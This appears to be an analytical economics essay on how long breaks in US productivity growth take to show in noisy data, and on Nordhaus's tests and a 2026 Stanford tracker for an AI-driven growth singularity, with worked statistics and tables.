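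The model also fits output better than living standards. When Roodman applied it to income per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. For most of the past, world output grew mainly through population growth, which is now slowing. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* makes this objection and adds that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which Roodman's model ignores. The runs of high values in the nineteenth century and low values since 1990 support the point about persistence. The commenter thinks allowing for it would delay any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

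Other critics doubt that history shows one long acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel finds it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a change from one kind of growth to another. He concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth in the future than a single long acceleration would suggest. The economist Robin Hanson had also described distinct kinds of growth in 2000, but he expected a much faster one to follow. He modeled world output as the sum of several components, each growing at its own steady rate, with a new one becoming dominant as foraging gave way to farming and farming to industry. Extrapolating from these few cases, he suggested that output in the next such period would double within days.

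Three or four modes are far too few to forecast when the next will arrive or how fast it will be. But Hanson's picture shows how a break can be under way long before it appears in total output. Suppose a new sector starts at 0.1% of an otherwise stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years. After 50 years it makes up about 1% of output and adds only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. It adds about 0.4 points after a century and about 2.4 after 150 years. Total output would barely grow for the first hundred years, but anyone watching the new sector, as Colquhoun watched cotton, would see it growing 4.7% a year from the start.

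## How long a break takes to show in the data

Most American forecasters took about five years to adjust to the breaks of the 1970s and 1990s. Whether that was slow depends on how soon anyone could have distinguished the breaks from ordinary variation in growth.

The yearly noise in US productivity growth is about 1.5 percentage points, roughly the size of either break, and quarterly figures are far noisier. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a November 2006 New York Fed article by Kahn and Rich, reports that annualized quarterly growth had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points around a mean of 2.3%. Growth had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947, so a single quarter provides almost no information about the trend.

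### A rule for updating the trend

Edge and colleagues treat productivity growth in any year as the trend plus noise, and let the trend itself move a little at random each year. A forecaster observes growth but not how it divides between trend and noise. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, then reduces to one line:

new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual growth − old estimate).

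The term in brackets is the surprise, and the gain is the share of it that the forecaster attributes to the trend. The best gain depends on φ, the variance of the yearly changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise:

gain = (φ ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4 ÷ φ) − 1).

Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 a year, based on an earlier estimate of 0.03 a quarter. That gain corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. If the noise is 1.5 points, the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points a year.

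Suppose the trend falls from 3% to 1.5% and growth is then exactly 1.5% every year. In the first year, growth is 1.5 points below the estimate, so the estimate falls by 0.17 points to 2.83%. The estimate closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so after *n* years it has covered 1 − 0.885^*n* of the shift. It covers 46% after five years, 71% after ten, and 90% after about nineteen.

A higher gain makes the estimate adjust faster but also react more to noise. The table compares the three gains that Edge and colleagues tried. The last column shows how much the estimate would typically differ from an unchanging trend, with yearly noise of 1.5 points.

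| Gain | Share of a shift covered after 5 years | After 10 years | Typical error with a constant trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 33% | 56% | 0.30 |
| 0.115 | 46% | 71% | 0.37 |
| 0.219 | 71% | 92% | 0.53 |

Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the data available each January and compared the results with published forecasts. The change since 1995 in the rule's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of the change in the Survey of Professional Forecasters average through 2003, and the gap was 0.3 points in 2004. Both estimates dipped in 1997 and 2002 and jumped in 2000. The rule matched published forecasts less closely in the 1970s. By early 1974 the Council of Economic Advisers had already cut its estimate by 0.4 points, while the rule's estimate was slightly higher than in 1970.

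Five years after a shift, the rule's estimate has adjusted by less than half the full amount, yet the forecasters had adjusted almost fully by then. Errors in the early data explain part of the difference, because they made the rule adjust faster in both episodes than it would have with better data. When Edge and colleagues reran the rule on the revised data of 2004, its estimate rose by 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000, compared with 0.6 points using the data available at the time. For the 1970s, the estimate fell by 0.6 points by 1980 with the revised data, instead of 1.2 points.

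The close fit shows how forecasters behaved, but not that they used the best gain. Estimates of the gain are very imprecise. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90% confidence interval includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes. The rule also assumes that the trend moves a little every year. Under that assumption, a shift of 1.5 points in a single year would be about eight times the typical change, so the rule is poorly suited to rare, large breaks.

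Forecast errors also last a long time. In *Long-Run Growth Uncertainty*, Kuang and Mitra (2016) compared long-run forecasts with a trend line fitted afterward. For output per hour, the gap between forecast and trend in one year correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the gap in the next. Their data cover at most 24 years and the trend line is very smooth, which favors a high correlation. They also found that forecasts of long-run output growth were higher when output was above its trend, so forecasters seem to mistake part of each boom for lasting growth. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) gives a newer example of forecasters following the recent past. By 2023 they had lowered their ten-year forecast of productivity growth to 1.3%, when growth may have been picking up.

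### Testing for a break and dating it

A formal break test starts from the assumption that average growth never changed. The p-value is the probability of finding a sign of a break at least as strong as the one in the data if that assumption is true. Researchers usually accept a break only if the p-value is below 5%.

Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in data from 1948 to 2003. The p-value was about 10% for the nonfarm business sector, the series economists follow most closely, and about 1% for the whole business sector, which includes farms. More than fifty years of data containing two widely accepted breaks were therefore not enough to establish a break in the nonfarm series at the usual significance level.

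The test's design contributes to this result. Researchers who don't know the date of a break in advance have to try many dates, and one of them may look like a break by chance. To allow for this, a common version of the test requires a difference of about three standard errors instead of two. A test for a single break also works poorly when growth falls and later recovers, because any single dividing date leaves fast and slow years on the same side.

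Researchers can date a break by fitting separate averages before and after each possible date, then choosing the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Hansen illustrated such methods with data on labor productivity in durable goods manufacturing. Only the years near the break help much in dating it, so adding decades of older data barely improves the precision of the estimated date.

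Different methods find different numbers of breaks. Benati's *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* allowed for several breaks and a gradually moving trend, and found both the slowdown of the 1970s and the recovery of the 1990s. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, found only one break, most likely in the early 1970s, when growth fell from about 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. It infers people's beliefs about growth from the behaviour of households and firms, and concludes that those beliefs did not adjust until the early to mid-2000s. Forecasters had lowered their published figures by 1979, so the thirty-year delay may partly result from fitting a single break to a period that included a decade of faster growth.

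### Adding wages and consumption

In standard growth theory, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked grow at the same long-run rate as output per hour, so a change in trend should appear in all three series. Kahn and Rich combined the three and used hours worked to separate out the business cycle. Their model allows two trend growth rates, one high and one low, and calculates the probability that the economy is currently in each regime. In a 2003 paper, they found that productivity data alone were not enough to establish the changes of regime.

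A simplified calculation shows why the extra series help. It uses trend rates of 1.3% and 3.0%, close to the model's estimates, and yearly noise of 1.5 points. Suppose an economist initially sees a 10% chance that the economy has moved to the faster rate. A year of 3.0% growth is about 1.9 times as likely under the faster trend, so it raises the probability to 17%. If growth stayed at 3.0%, the probability would pass 50% only in the fourth year. If pay and consumption provided equally strong evidence with independent noise, it would reach 84% after two years. The true gain is smaller because a recession disturbs all three series at once.

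Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data available each August. The probability of fast growth had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. This would have put the model a year ahead of most forecasters. But they designed it after the 1990s acceleration had become clear, and they reported detection within two years in the 2003 paper but within one quarter in another version of their paper.

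The next break was a fairer test of the model. For about a year from mid-2005, the model showed signs that productivity growth had slowed, because hourly pay appeared to be growing more slowly. Statisticians then revised pay growth upward, and the signs disappeared. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich concluded that productivity was still on the fast path it had followed since 1996. In *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, Kahn and Rich (2011) dated the return of slow growth to 2004, which meant the model's earlier signs of a slowdown had been correct.

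The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which updates the model, nevertheless counts this episode as detected within two years. It uses only the data set from August of each year, so it leaves out the reversal of November 2006. It does report several false alarms, mainly around turning points such as the recession of 2007–09. In 2021, extreme pandemic figures also caused the model to give some indication of faster growth, but the signal had faded by 2022.

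In August 2024 the model still classified the economy as being in the slow regime. By November the probability of fast growth was 41%. One new quarter of data had arrived, but the change came mainly from a revision of the national accounts, which raised annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay. Revisions this small can shift the probability substantially when the two possible trends are only 1.7 points apart.

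In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella use a model in which both long-run output growth and the size of business cycles can change. They find that long-run US growth declined before the 2008 recession, and say the model detects such shifts "in a timely and reliable manner" in real-time data. This is plausible, because using more information should shorten the delay. But they already knew about the slowdown when they tested the model on it, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the model would raise over the coming decades.

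### The number of years needed

A simple formula gives the delay for a break of any size. Assume that an observer knows the old average exactly, knows when the break would have begun, and has yearly growth rates with independent noise. The average of *n* years has a standard error equal to the noise divided by √*n*. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the observer announces faster growth only when the new average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the old one. For an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true shift has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting the shift equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

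years needed ≈ 6.2 × (noise ÷ shift)².

The table applies the formula with noise of 1.5 points. For an even chance of detection, the 6.2 becomes 2.7.

| Lasting rise in growth (points) | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 56 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For a break of 1.5 points, like the two American ones, the formula gives a detection time of about six years. Forecasters needed about five, so noise in the data, rather than unusual stubbornness, accounts for most of their delay. Detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the break's size, so a break one third as large takes nine times as long to detect.

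Real observers also have to estimate the old average. With only fifteen earlier years of data, they would need about ten years instead of six to detect a shift of 1.5 points, and nearly two hundred to detect a shift of 1 point. They would never have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 points, because uncertainty about the old average alone is too large.

The formula assumes growth jumps to its new rate all at once. If growth instead rose by half a percentage point each year, the same test would need between five and six years to detect the change, by which time growth would be more than 2.5 points above the old trend. Both delays are measured from when growth begins to change, so they leave open whether anything could give warning before then.

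Someone who must decide sooner, such as a budget office or an investor, can act on a 40% probability of a break if being wrong would not do too much harm. They do not have to wait for a test to detect the break at the 5% level.

### The dispute over US productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote in the Financial Times that an AI-driven productivity take-off was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his argument. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He relied partly on a revision that cut estimated job gains for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output continued to grow at a healthy pace.

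Brynjolfsson's explanation is the "J-curve". Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology first spend heavily on installing it and reorganizing their work, and the gains appear only later. He thinks the United States is now moving into this "harvest phase", but also said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

Even if the 2.7% figure is right, it is weak evidence of a faster trend. With a trend still at 1.4% and noise of 1.5 points, growth would reach 2.7% or more in about one year in five. Under the Cleveland Fed's two trend rates, growth of 2.7% is about 1.5 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. The first official figure for 2025 was half a point lower, at 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. Growth of 2.2% is close to halfway between the two trend rates, so it is almost equally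 likely in either regime and provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers another explanation for the pickup in productivity growth. He thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and have been reducing the excess since. This raises output per hour, even without new technology. Labor productivity growth increased from about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022. Output growth barely changed, but annual growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

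If Luck is right, the gain raises the level of productivity but not its long-term growth rate, because firms can shed surplus workers only once. He estimates that if the part of the pickup due to slower labor growth proves temporary, the federal government will borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than in forecasts that assume it lasts.

Luck also compared industries, which gives him more observations than a few years of national data. The industries that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 later cut hours the most. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is good evidence against AI as the main cause of the pickup through 2024. The detailed industry data end that year, so they do not test Brynjolfsson's claim that a take-off became visible in 2025.

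For the more recent period, Luck cites a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. It grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. Such slow TFP growth is hard to reconcile with a boom already under way. But it is one year of a volatile series that statisticians will revise, so it deserves the same caution as Brynjolfsson's 2.7%.

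The two economists also make different assumptions about investment. Luck notes that growth in capital has slowed. He finds this hard to reconcile with large investments in labor-saving technology, unless statisticians are badly mismeasuring intangible capital, such as software and new ways of organizing work. Brynjolfsson and two coauthors argued in 2021 that official figures understate such capital. More years of the same productivity data will not settle the disagreement, because they will contain the same measurement error.

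Revisions have continued to change estimates of US productivity growth. In March 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its figures for hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. In June it cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the estimate for the second quarter rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

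The same November release put productivity growth in the third quarter at 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up only 0.1%. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter. That is close to the 2.2% average since late 2019, so growth did not speed up further in the year after the supposed take-off.

Productivity growth has averaged 0.7 percentage points more since late 2019 than the 1.5% of 2007–19. By the formula, it takes about 28 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and fewer than seven have passed. If the trend had stayed at 1.5%, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), which uses an updated regime-switching model, similarly finds no strong evidence yet of a high-growth period, though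 it notes that signals were also mixed early in the 1990s acceleration.

The data can already rule out a much larger change. If trend growth had jumped from 1.5% to 6.5% in late 2025, the chance of growth as low as 2.1% over the following year would have been only about one in 600. If trend growth had instead risen by half a point at that time, the chance of detecting the rise would not reach 80% until about 2081.

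## Tests for an approaching economic singularity

Nordhaus argues that a singularity is not near, and his argument does not depend on anyone's forecast. He built a growth model in which a singularity can occur, worked out how the economy should change as one approaches, and looked for those changes in US data. He circulated the study in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021. The figures below come from the 2017 draft unless otherwise stated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the same six tests for the published article as appear in the draft. The article's introduction, reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), still concludes that the singularity is not near but calls that conclusion "tentative".

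### How growth can rise without limit

Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year. Nordhaus points out that this alone implies nothing about growth in the whole economy, because people also need goods that are not electronic, such as food, and production requires labor, energy and materials as well as computation.

His model has two inputs. Information capital improves at a constant, rapid rate, while labor stands for every input that grows slowly or not at all. If *K* is the amount of information capital and *A* its quality, then *A* × *K* is effective capital, the quantity that matters for production. People invest a fixed share *s* of output *Y*, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, so *K* grows at the rate *s* × *Y* ÷ *K* − δ. Growth of output is then

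growth of *Y* = α × (growth of *A* + *s* × *Y* ÷ *K* − δ) + (1 − α) × growth of labor,

where α is the capital share.

The elasticity of substitution determines how the capital share, α, changes as effective capital becomes abundant. If the elasticity is exactly one, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With a capital share of one third, capital quality improving by 10% a year and a constant labor force, output grows by 5% a year. If the elasticity is below one, α falls toward zero, and output eventually grows no faster than labor.

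If the elasticity is above one, α rises toward one and output becomes proportional to effective capital, so *Y* ÷ *K* rises as fast as quality does. Because people reinvest a fixed share of output, *K*'s growth rate then rises every year. If quality improves by 10% a year, the part of growth that comes from investment doubles about every seven years. The growth rate of output eventually passes any level, but output does not become infinite on a particular date, as it does in Roodman's equation.

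Nordhaus found this result surprising, so he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor thousands of years away. He assumed constant labor, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital quality improving by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded 200% a year, the top of his chart's scale. Wage growth reached 200% a year in year 80. Capital ended up with almost all of the income, but total income grew so fast that workers became much richer even as labor's share shrank.

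The timing depends heavily on the elasticity. When the elasticity is constant, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity. For the capital share to rise from one third to 80%, that ratio must rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. The table shows how much effective capital per worker must grow, and how long that would take at a constant 15% a year (10% from better quality and 5% from more equipment). The actual time would be shorter because investment speeds up along the way.

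| Elasticity | Increase in effective capital per worker | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion times | 164 |
| 1.25 | 33,000 times | 74 |
| 1.5 | 512 times | 45 |
| 2 | 64 times | 30 |

An economist who knows only that the elasticity is somewhat above one therefore knows very little about the date.

Nordhaus argues that growth of this kind is physically possible even though production uses energy and materials, because the amounts needed per unit of output can fall as fast as output rises. His example is that the energy required for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He gives no comparable figure for food or steel.

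### Six tests on US data

Each test compares one prediction of the model with US data. The table gives the main figures and Nordhaus's verdicts. The information capital figures are the sum of his shares for information-processing equipment and for intellectual property such as software and research.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Estimates from 0.48 to 1.27, depending on method and period | Ambiguous |
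| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Down by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Productivity accelerating outside the technology industries, a sign of mismeasurement | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

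The elasticity is the most important number in the model, but the data constrain it only weakly. Earlier studies that Nordhaus reviews estimate it at between 0.7, for US manufacturing, and about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technological progress helps capital and labor equally, but 0.66 if he allows it to favor one of them. All of his estimates that allow for such a bias are below one.

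In his model all progress goes into capital, which suggests that the lower estimates are the relevant ones. But government statisticians already adjust their figures for improvements in equipment quality, so the capital data may include part of that progress. He also sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and writes that on this question the data "speak softly if at all".

Nordhaus also calculated elasticities for information capital alone. The estimates for 1929–2015 look more favorable to a singularity, at 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property, but the figure for computers in 2000–15 is only 0.60. These estimates also compare information capital with other kinds of capital, not with labor. A business that replaces filing cabinets with a database raises this elasticity without replacing any workers, and replacing workers is what drives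 growth in the model.

The model's central prediction is that productivity growth will rise, and the negative result is clear. A positive result would have been harder to interpret, because productivity growth can rise for reasons unrelated to information capital.

The capital stock gives mixed results. The amount of software grew 18.2% a year faster than output in 1960–90, but only 3.2% a year faster in 2000–12. For computers the gap narrowed from 21.1% a year in the 1990s to 6.3%. Information capital was still growing faster than output, but by a shrinking margin, and it was too small a part of the total to raise the overall ratio of capital to output. Its share of the value of all private capital rose, mainly because of software and research, although the share of computers fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012.

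In the last test, Nordhaus responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underestimate how fast information technology improves, the missing gains should appear in the industries that buy it. An airline that uses better software to fill its planes carries more passengers with the same measured inputs, so its TFP rises. Between 1987 and 2014, TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics. Air transportation came next at 2.7%, and most industries were far below that. There was no general acceleration.

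This test cannot detect gains that go directly to consumers, who bought 23% of information technology goods and services in 2002. Those purchases equaled about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumed that official figures understate productivity growth for these products by at most 10 percentage points a year. In both the 2015 and 2017 drafts, he put the effect on total productivity growth at 0.025 points and concluded that it hardly mattered. But 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. Understating growth by 0.25 points a year would not hide a singularity, but it would equal a quarter of the TFP growth measured in 2000–14.

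Besides these six tests, Nordhaus examined whether consumer demand was speeding up growth. If people spent a rising share of their budgets on products whose prices were falling fast, total growth would rise toward the growth rate of the industries that make them. Data on up to 89 categories of spending since 1929 show that spending has shifted slightly away from such products, which has lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward them could not produce a singularity in his model, because total growth could not exceed that of the fastest-growing industry.

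### From a rising capital share to the year 2100

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when they would reach the levels of a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. If the share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it gets there in 2100. The date implies a starting share of about 40% in 2015:

(80 − 40) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 85 years.

He calls the exercise primitive and estimates that the choice of sample period could change the wait by 20 years in either direction. In his summary, he rounds the wait to 100 years.

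That margin looks too narrow. By his own figures, the capital share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would not reach 80% until about 2215. The 80% threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from a simulation in which capital quality improves by 10% a year. With faster improvement, growth would pass 20% at a lower capital share. If a share of 60% were enough, the trend of 0.47 points a year would reach it around 2058.

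It is also unclear what the rising capital share measures. Nordhaus counts all income other than employee compensation as capital income, so his figure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and part of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or to measurement error. Nordhaus therefore considers his figure a probable upper bound, and says economists do not understand the causes of the rise well enough to connect it to information capital.

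Nordhaus says only that information capital will take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Its share grew by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2150. But the 80% threshold has no basis in the model, which treats all capital as information capital and so cannot show what mix of capital would come before a singularity.

### Hanson's criticism of the model

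Robin Hanson, who expected a new and much faster mode of growth, responded to the 2015 draft in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that the data contradict four of the model's six predictions about the direction of change, and that the best estimates of the elasticity are below one, in which case the model produces no singularity. Hanson considered this the failure of one model, "far from the only possible" economic model of a singularity. He still thought it set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fit the data better.

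Nordhaus does not cite the post in his 2017 draft, but some of his changes are relevant to it. He made the elasticity the first test and judged the result ambiguous, which is less definite than Hanson's reading. He also moved two of the four failed predictions to an appendix. One was that the price of capital relative to wages should fall at an increasing rate, but the decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% a year in 2000–12. The other was that wage growth should accelerate, but it slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–13. The 2017 score of three negative results therefore looks slightly better for the model than the earlier four, although the evidence had not improved.

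Given Hanson's point, the failed tests may show that the economy is far from the kind of singularity Nordhaus modeled. They may also show that any singularity would come about in some other way, in which case several of the tests use the wrong indicators.

Nordhaus himself describes another way it could happen, taken from theories in which research produces knowledge:

new knowledge per year = (share of output spent on research × output)^β.

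If β is above one, doubling research spending more than doubles the yearly flow of new knowledge. This knowledge raises output, which pays for more research, and growth accelerates without limit. He sets this mechanism aside because productivity growth has not accelerated and because economists usually expect research to have diminishing returns.

A singularity of this kind would still appear as rising productivity growth, so that test is useful whatever the mechanism. But this second theory does not require capital's share of income, or information capital's share of all capital, to rise first. The extrapolations to 2100 and beyond use only those two shares, so they depend much more on Nordhaus's particular model than his finding about productivity does.

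One commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* rejected parts of the model, including the very high share of information capital, but thought the conclusion still held. In that commenter's view, the tests amount to two pieces of evidence: productivity is not accelerating, and the trends in capital fit a singularity only on a timescale of a century or more. Another objection was that the study uses a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with stronger built-in assumptions than Roodman's.

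### The Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would let economists keep a running scoreboard. On June 10, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a set of AI Economic Indicators, one part of which continues his work with monthly updates. The lab first called this part the Takeoff Tracker and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July 1. In his published article, Nordhaus describes the tests as able to give early warning, whereas the lab says it chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators".

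The lab kept the tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity test because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also dropped the test of mismeasured productivity because nobody regularly publishes an estimate of gains that the standard accounts leave out, but it plans to add such an estimate from another of its projects.

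The lab left out the capital-output ratio because the ratio might move in either direction. It differs from Nordhaus partly because the two measure capital in different units. Nordhaus measures capital by its effectiveness, *A* × *K*, which rises relative to output as capital replaces labor. The lab expects each unit of capital to produce more and more, so that capital eventually falls relative to output. Both results follow from Nordhaus's equations, in which *Y* ÷ *K* eventually rises as fast as capital quality improves. The official data he used adjust imperfectly for quality, so it is hard to say which way the ratio should move in them. His negative result on this test is therefore weaker than it looks.

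The three tests supply five of the tracker's twelve indicators, because the lab measures information capital in three ways. The lab added real interest rates and growth in output, labor productivity, energy consumption and electricity generation. The last two indicators measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain, one for electronics and the other for whichever industry has the highest share. If the share reached 100% for a product, machines could make it and all its inputs without labor.

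To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from that trend. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and compares them with the indicator's actual average over the past year. An average in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence. An average in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral. The table shows the ratings of July 1, 2026.

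| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labor productivity and energy consumption; capital's full share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
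| Contradictory | None |

In the June edition the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated real interest rates neutral, and the other eleven ratings were the same.

An indicator can receive a strong rating without any change in its behavior, because the lab centers the simulations on the trend's value in 2010 instead of extending the trend into the simulated years. For example, a share that stood at 22% in 2010 and has always risen by 0.2 percentage points a year would be 25.3% by mid-2026. If the simulated values cluster around 22% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the threshold for strong evidence is about 23.6%. The share would have passed that level in 2018, so it would count as strong evidence in 2026 even though its growth never sped up.

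The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately counts the persistence of a trend as evidence of a transformation, and requires an indicator that had been falling to make up lost ground before it counts. This fits Nordhaus's model, in which a steadily rising capital share is part of the approach to a singularity. But a trend that began before 2010 could easily continue whether or not AI is about to transform the economy, so its continuation is weak evidence either way.

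Both of the strong ratings are of this kind. The lab writes in its notes that each indicator "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement", and it doesn't mention an acceleration in either note. The two ratings also correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus found positive, while productivity growth, which he found negative, is neutral in the tracker. The overall pattern has hardly changed with about a decade of additional data.

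Taken together, the ratings lean toward a transformation. If the indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, the thresholds would produce an average of 0.6 strong ratings, 1.8 mild, 7.2 neutral and 2.4 contradictory among the twelve. The actual counts are two, four, six and zero. If these fluctuations were independent, the chance of two or more strong ratings would be about 12%, and the chance of no contradictory ones about 7%. But the indicators are not independent, since software enters two of them directly and high investment in computing can raise several at once. Even taken at face value, the counts are evidence only that something has changed since 2010, which could be software's slowly growing importance rather than the start of a singularity.

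## Whether the tests could detect a sharp acceleration late in the decade

Nordhaus found no sign of rising productivity growth, and the Stanford lab gave growth in output and productivity a neutral rating in July 2026. Results like these are evidence against a coming acceleration only if it would already have affected the data. The size of that early effect would depend on the path of growth as it rises.

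### Two paths to 20% growth

Two invented paths show how much this matters. Both start from growth of 2% a year and reach 20%, Nordhaus's mark for a singularity, in 2034. On the gradual path, growth rises a little every year after 2016, according to the formula

growth = 40 ÷ (2036 − year) percent.

On the late path, growth stays at about 2% until 2026, when AI adds 0.1 percentage points. The addition then doubles every year.

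| Year | Growth on the gradual path (%) | Growth on the late path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 2028 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 2032 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 2034 | 20.0 | 27.6 |

Suppose an economist knows that the old trend was 2%, faces yearly noise of 1.5 points and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. A ten-year average has a standard error of 0.47 points, so the economist announces faster growth if the average exceeds about 2.8%. On the gradual path, growth averages 2.9% over 2017–26, which gives a 58% chance of detecting the change and a 42% chance of finding nothing. If the trend has not changed, the chance of finding nothing is 95%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.44. Someone who gave the gradual path a 10% probability should lower it to about 5% if the test finds nothing.

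On the late path, growth in 2026 is only 2.1%. A test on that year alone would detect the acceleration 6% of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate. Adding earlier years makes the test slightly worse, because they contain almost no extra growth. If the test found nothing, a 10% probability of the late path would fall to 9.9%.

These figures make the test look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because a real economist does not know the old trend exactly. An economist who looked for an upward slope in the ten yearly values, without assuming a starting level, would detect the gradual path only 34% of the time. Finding no slope would lower a 10% probability of that path to about 7%.

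The Stanford lab's neutral rating for output growth is about as informative. If the lab's simulations had noise of 1.5 percentage points around a 2% trend, output growth would be rated neutral 60% of the time without an acceleration. It would be rated neutral 34% of the time on the gradual path, where growth over the year to mid-2026 is about 3.8%. The neutral rating would then lower the probability of the gradual path from 10% to about 6% and leave the probability of the late path almost unchanged.

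Nordhaus's data ended in 2014 or 2015, before either path departs from 2%, so his negative result on growth is not evidence against either. It does count against a version of the gradual path that started earlier. If the same formula had applied since 1996, growth would have doubled from 1% to 2% by 2016, but US productivity growth slowed around 2005.

### How firm the year 2100 is

Nordhaus's extrapolation to 2100 assumes that the capital share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year. In his model, the speed of that rise depends on the elasticity and the growth of effective capital per worker, both of which could change. In logarithms, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share grows at (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity) times the growth of effective capital per worker. A rise in the capital share from 40% to 80% increases this ratio sixfold, from two thirds to 4. The table shows how long that increase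 would take at different speeds, and how much the capital share would rise in the first year.

| Elasticity | Yearly growth of effective capital per worker | Years from 40% to 80% | Rise in the first year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12% | 79 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 32 | 1.4 |
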